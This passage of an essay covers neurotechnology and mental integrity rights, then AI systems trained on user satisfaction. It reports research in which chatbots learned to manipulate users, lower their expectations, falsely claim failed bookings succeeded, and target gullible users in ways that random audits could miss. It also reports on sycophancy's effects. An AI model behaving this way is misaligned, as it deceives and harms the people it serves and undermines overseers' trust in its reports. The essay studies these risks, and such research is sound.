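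American rules cover altering mood, but they mainly address physical safety and what companies claim. Several states, including Colorado and California, have passed their own neurotechnology laws, which protect neural data.

### A right to mental integrity

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Ienca and Andorno proposed a right to mental integrity to protect people whose devices a criminal might hack to interfere with their brains. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the American Convention on Human Rights already protect mental integrity by name. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025) finds broad agreement on which interests need protection, but disagreement over whether to create new rights or reinterpret existing ones. An advisory committee of the UN's Human Rights Council leans towards reinterpreting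 existing rights.

Such a right clearly forbids secretly calming a prisoner with ultrasound, but its implications for someone who agrees to be calmed are less clear. Inglese and Lavazza suggest that devices should detect and block any unauthorised change to the brain, but a woman who has chosen to suppress her dissatisfaction has authorised the change. They accept medical treatment if the patient gives informed consent and can stop the stimulation. For other uses, *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* concludes that people should not be free to waive their mental integrity completely, because they may be unable to go back if an implant cannot be removed or switched off, or if they have changed too much.

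The right to mental integrity could also count against reversal. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024) discusses the woman in San Francisco whose closed-loop implant relieved her depression. If the implant has become part of her mind, removing it could violate that right. *Consent in flux* (2026) examines the same argument about removing an implant against the patient's will. A patient could therefore appeal to the same right to refuse an implant before the operation or to keep it afterwards.

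*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) proposes banning non-medical implants until researchers understand their effects on the mind. The ban would avoid the problem for now and deprive people of little, since nobody has shown that an implant can improve a healthy person's mood. It would not apply to ultrasound helmets, which may reach healthy people sooner.

Dore-Horgan and Douglas, in *Thinking What We Want*, give a reason not to make such bans too wide. They argue that people have a moral right to acquire control over their own thoughts, and that others should not obstruct them. They give the example of a woman who copes well with intrusive memories of a mugging but badly wants to be rid of them. If a device could block these memories when she chose, it is hard to see why the state should stop her from using it merely because she isn't ill. They add that the right does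 not cover control that a person would use wrongly.

They also doubt that taking a drug always counts as gaining control, because some drugs are addictive or produce states that the user can't control. It is also useful to ask whether a device that suppresses dissatisfaction gives its user more control. A woman who can quiet a particular worry for an evening, and will care about it again in the morning, has more control over her mind than before. If the device also removes any wish she might have had to switch it off, she arguably has less control over her mind, even though she still holds the remote.

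## AI systems that optimise for reported satisfaction

In the cases so far, a doctor, a company or the woman herself decided whether to raise her mood. AI systems could also make that choice, and many already learn from people's ratings. If training rewards a system whenever users say they are satisfied, the system can earn the reward by improving a user's situation or by changing the user so that she expects less. The second can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour brings good ratings.

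In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version, in which a very capable AI system with the goal of making people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more everyday version in *Human Compatible* (2019), which requires only a program that learns from clicks, rather than a machine with enormous power over people. He argued that an algorithm that selects content to get clicks can get more of them by changing its users, so that their clicks become easier to predict, than by only learning what they like.

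### Repairing the problem or lowering the standard

Suppose a woman complains to an AI assistant about the damp in her rented flat. The assistant can press her landlord for a repair, which works 60 per cent of the time, or lower her expectations by persuading her that all flats are like this, which works 90 per cent of the time. A satisfactory result counts as 1 and an unsatisfactory one as 0.

| Strategy | Average score by her later standards | Average score by her original standards |
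|---|---|---|
| Press for a repair | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lower her expectations | 0.9 | 0 |

An assistant that learns from her later ratings will lower her expectations. Giving some weight to her original standards prevents this only if the weight is large enough. If her original standards have weight w and her later standards have weight 1 − w, lowering her expectations scores 0.9 × (1 − w), which is more than 0.6 whenever w is below one third.

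Now suppose the assistant can try both strategies and stops as soon as she is satisfied. If it tries the repair first, she ends up satisfied with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. If it tries reassurance first, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, which is also 0.96. Her ratings give the assistant no reason to prefer either order, but the landlord repairs the flat 60 per cent of the time in the first case and 6 per cent in the second. Even a tiny penalty for effort would favour starting with reassurance, because the assistant would then rarely have to deal with the landlord.

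But her original standards are not always the right ones to use. If the landlord is about to demolish the building, nobody will repair the flat, and helping her to mind the damp less for a few weeks would be kind. If she sees mould wherever there is a shadow, her dissatisfaction is a false alarm like those in OCD, and lowering her standards may be the cure.

### Whose preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) examines this difficulty in general. In its main example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without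 guilt and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

AI researchers usually represent what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each action in each situation a numerical score. They normally assume that this rule stays the same. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the rule depends on the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change θ, so the total score for a series of actions depends on which θ we use to judge them.

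Suppose the system takes three actions, a₀, a₁ and a₂. The person is in state θ₀ at the start, θ₁ and θ₂ before the second and third actions, and θ₃ at the end. We write R(θ, a) for the score that she would give action a in state θ. Three of the possible totals are:

initial preferences: R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₀, a₁) + R(θ₀, a₂)

preferences at the time: R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂)

final preferences: R(θ₃, a₀) + R(θ₃, a₁) + R(θ₃, a₂)

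Carroll and colleagues apply this to Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob's initial preferences give each showing a score of −100, and his preferences after conversion give it 100. For simplicity, assume that doing nothing scores 0. After three showings, the total is −300 by his initial preferences, −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by his preferences at the time of each showing, and 300 by his final preferences. A system that maximises either of the last two totals will convert him.

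Users' final preferences are a poor standard for judging the system because the system produced them. But relying on their initial preferences can also lead to bad results. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot maximises what he approved of at the start, it will encourage these patterns even after he might have come to question them. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. A system that followed his initial wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

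Changing the story without changing the scores can reverse our opinion of what the system should do. If we replace the conspiracy theories with an exercise class that Bob dreads at first and later loves, most of us would be glad that someone had talked him into it. So a designer can't identify the right judge from the scores alone.

Planning less far ahead does not solve the problem either. Converting Bob produces a net gain only from the third step, so a system that looked one or two steps ahead and used his preferences at the time would have no reason to do it. But such a system might show people clickbait, which gets clicks now and loses their trust later. Carroll and colleagues also consider a simple class of cases in which a change of preferences is permanent. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead and uses the person's preferences at the time will always bring about the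 change if her average score afterwards is higher than the best average possible without it.

One paper compares eight definitions of alignment, each specifying what an AI system should maximise to act according to a person's preferences.

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | What she wanted earlier counts for nothing |
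| Those she has at the start | The system may lock them in, or make her miserable later |
| Those she would have developed without the system | It cannot help her to improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | There may be almost nothing it can do |
| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | Quick forms of influence still pay, and the system is less capable |
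| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which set that is |
| Every set she could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

All eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare either risk harmful influence or are so cautious that the system may be useless. They conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

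The last definition does work in our example of the damp flat. By the woman's original standards, pressing for a repair scores 0.6, while reassurance and doing nothing both score 0. By her lowered standards the flat is already fine, so all three score 1. Pressing for a repair is therefore the best option by her original standards and no worse than the others by her lowered ones. The example is unusually easy, though, because the repair harms nobody and we assumed we knew both sets of standards.

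### Permissible change and manipulation

Carroll and colleagues mostly ask which preferences should count, but it also matters how a person came to have them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes of preference from manipulation. It points out that people have meta-preferences, which are preferences about what they want, such as a wish not to have racist instincts. People also have preferences about how their preferences should change. A woman may be happy to end up liking her job more, but only if the change comes from learning something about it.

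Franklin and colleagues draw on tests from Ben Colburn and Cass Sunstein. Colburn objects to changes in preference caused by a process the person was unaware of, because she then cannot understand why she has her new preferences. His test rules out subliminal influence but allows learning and deliberate work on one's own character. Sunstein considers an influence manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice.

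By these tests, a chatbot may help a woman to envy her sister less if she has asked it to and understands its method. An assistant that tells her damp is normal because reassured users give better ratings fails Colburn's test, since she doesn't know that this is why it says so. In a real example of more acceptable influence, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had an AI system argue with people who believed in conspiracy theories. The system gave reasons that participants could check and dispute. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and stayed lower for at least two months.

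The tests are harder to apply to an electrode, because electrical stimulation bypasses the patient's capacity for reflective choice. The patient can still reflect on whether to have the electrode, and that may be enough to make the resulting change permissible. An AI system could alter a person's views about how her preferences should change, so it is safer to ask for those views beforehand.

### Training on users' ratings

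In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would learn such behaviour from ratings. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and approved if they got it. The chatbot at first gave mostly unobjectionable answers, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage these users to do what they wanted.

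In the setting closest to the damp flat, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to disapprove when the chatbot admitted this. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants the trip has no reason to be dissatisfied about the failed booking.

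When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to target them by looking for signs that they were gullible or too dependent on it, and treated the others properly. Someone who checked a random sample of its conversations could easily have missed the problem. Williams and colleagues added safety training, which reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using another AI system to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

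These users were simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people are like them. A milder problem has occurred outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

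### Flattery after a quarrel

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery by an AI system. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the best-known experiments on its effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from an online forum, all by writers whom other members had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

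In two of their experiments, about 800 people each imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of approval, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
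|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People liked the approving replies more, and were less inclined to apologise or change after reading them. In their letters to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Neither judgement differed significantly according to whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written it.

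The effects are clear, but we don't know how much of them flattery caused. In the third experiment, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference may therefore come from the second chatbot making people feel guiltier. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

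The real conflicts also had no independent verdict, so some participants may have been in the right. A person whose partner bullies her, for example, may be better off without an urge to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of poor judgement, because the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. However, participants had less at stake in them.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

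*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with a neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues did not include. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations and felt more understood than users of the neutral one.

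However, they became less satisfied with their real social lives, which they rated at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This is the opposite of suppressing dissatisfaction. The chatbot may have raised the standard by which they judged other people, since they now felt almost as well understood by it as by their friends and family. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure only as exploratory.

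Compared with the neutral group, users of the flattering chatbot did not spend significantly less time with other people, feel less understood by them or become less intellectually humble. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This result gives some support to the idea that disapproval caused part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, although the two teams asked different questions.

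In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people had one conversation about a personal problem with either a flattering chatbot or a neutral one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were more likely to feel that they had discussed the problem enough. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. This may weaken dissatisfaction as a warning, because someone who feels she has talked enough may not mention the problem to a friend who would have given her better advice. She may also have got what she needed, but the researchers did not follow participants to find out.

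When 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A company that trained its chatbot on such choices would make it more flattering, even if it didn't intend to.

### Dependence and relief

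Evidence on dependence on chatbots is mixed. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the version of the chatbot people received had no significant effect. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who kept using social chatbots. Later wellbeing had almost no direct relation to heavier use at the start (−0.02, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09) or to confiding in the chatbot (0.01, −0.10 to 0.11). According to the paper's title, however, long-term use predicts lower wellbeing by reducing contact with other people. Such an indirect effect is possible, but observational data are weak evidence that chatbots cause it. The results also exclude people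 who stopped using their chatbots, who may have fared better or worse.

Chatbots can also relieve symptoms of mental illness. In a 2025 trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, Heinz and colleagues studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores fell by an average of about 6 points among users and less than 3 among people on a waiting list. Being on a waiting list can be discouraging, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit.

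None of these trials tested whether people lost any of their capacity to feel dissatisfied. A chatbot that calms a woman after a quarrel has changed what she thinks about that quarrel, and the next one may annoy her just as much. Soothing talk would come closer to suppression if, after months of it, she minded new problems less, including those she had never discussed with the chatbot. To test this, researchers would have to compare how people react to new setbacks before and after a long period of use.

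### Stimulators that aim for a better mood

An electrode can act on mood more directly than a chatbot, so it matters what an automated stimulator is designed to optimise. Mood ratings already influence these devices indirectly. For the closed-loop implant in San Francisco, doctors compared the patient's brain activity with her reports of her symptoms to choose the brain pattern that would trigger stimulation. But they fixed the stimulation settings themselves, and the device did not search for settings that would make her happier.

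In *Wired Emotions*, Steinert and Friedrich (2019) describe a system that infers a person's emotional state from brain waves recorded through the scalp and plays music to change it, for instance from neutral to happy. They also discuss a proposed "emotional prosthesis", which would combine a device that decodes emotions with a brain stimulator and might ease traumatic memories. They warn that such devices would partly regulate a person's emotions for her, which makes it less clear how far she is responsible for those emotions.

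Two patients whose doctors adjusted the current by hand show what a device that maximised a mood score might do. The man in Tübingen was happiest at 4 volts, so the device would have used that setting instead of the 3 volts that he and Synofzik agreed on. The man with Parkinson's disease whose doctors filmed him reported his best mood at the setting at which he behaved worst, and a device guided only by his questionnaire would have kept him there.

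If the device inferred mood from brain signals, it could also learn to produce the signals it interprets as good mood without making the person feel better. This could happen if the electrical current changed the signals but not the mood.

As a simple improvement, the device could aim for a range instead of a maximum. It would help when the patient's mood was very low and stop once it was normal, so its goal would not lead it to go from 3 volts to 4. But a constant, normal mood could still leave her unmoved by bad news. Her doctors could also check that her mood still rises and falls with events, and turn the device down if it doesn't.

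Her doctors could also judge the settings by whether she meets goals she chose before treatment, such as spending less time on rituals. But an apathetic patient may spend less time on rituals because she does less of everything, so the doctors would need to look at several measures together.

Such measures are hard to use automatically, mainly because in OCD mood responds to stimulation long before compulsions do. A device that tried a new setting every hour would collect plenty of information about mood but almost none about compulsions. It would be safer to let the device make quick adjustments only within limits set by clinicians, who could review those limits every few months based on how the patient was living. Steinert and Friedrich mention a related safeguard, a veto for the user, but like an off switch, it doesn't help if the user doesn't want to use it.

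### Would the EU's ban on manipulation apply?

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. Franklin and colleagues quote the 2021 draft, which covered only subliminal techniques. The final version, whose bans have applied since February 2025, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

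The ban could apply to the assistant in our example if it falsely told the woman that damp was harmless, and she stayed in the flat and became ill. The company's lack of intent to harm her would be no defence, because the Act covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. The company might still argue that a habit its assistant learned in training was not "purposefully" manipulative.

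The ban is much less likely to cover ordinary flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery changed people's judgements, but a slightly weaker wish to apologise would rarely amount to significant harm. Another provision bans exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It would protect some of the people whom a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment might target, but not those who are only gullible.

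The Act is harder to apply to brain stimulators. Its introductory text mentions brain-machine interfaces as a possible means of subliminal influence, but adds that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as treatment given with the patient's explicit consent. A company that secretly tuned a consumer headset to make its users buy more could well break the law if they suffered significant harm. But if a woman knowingly bought a headset to feel more content and then stayed in a bad marriage, it would be hard to show that the company had manipulated her, or even that she would otherwise have left.

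She would have more protection at work. The Act separately bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Her employer could not legally use such a system to detect when she was dissatisfied, even if he only wanted to cheer her up.
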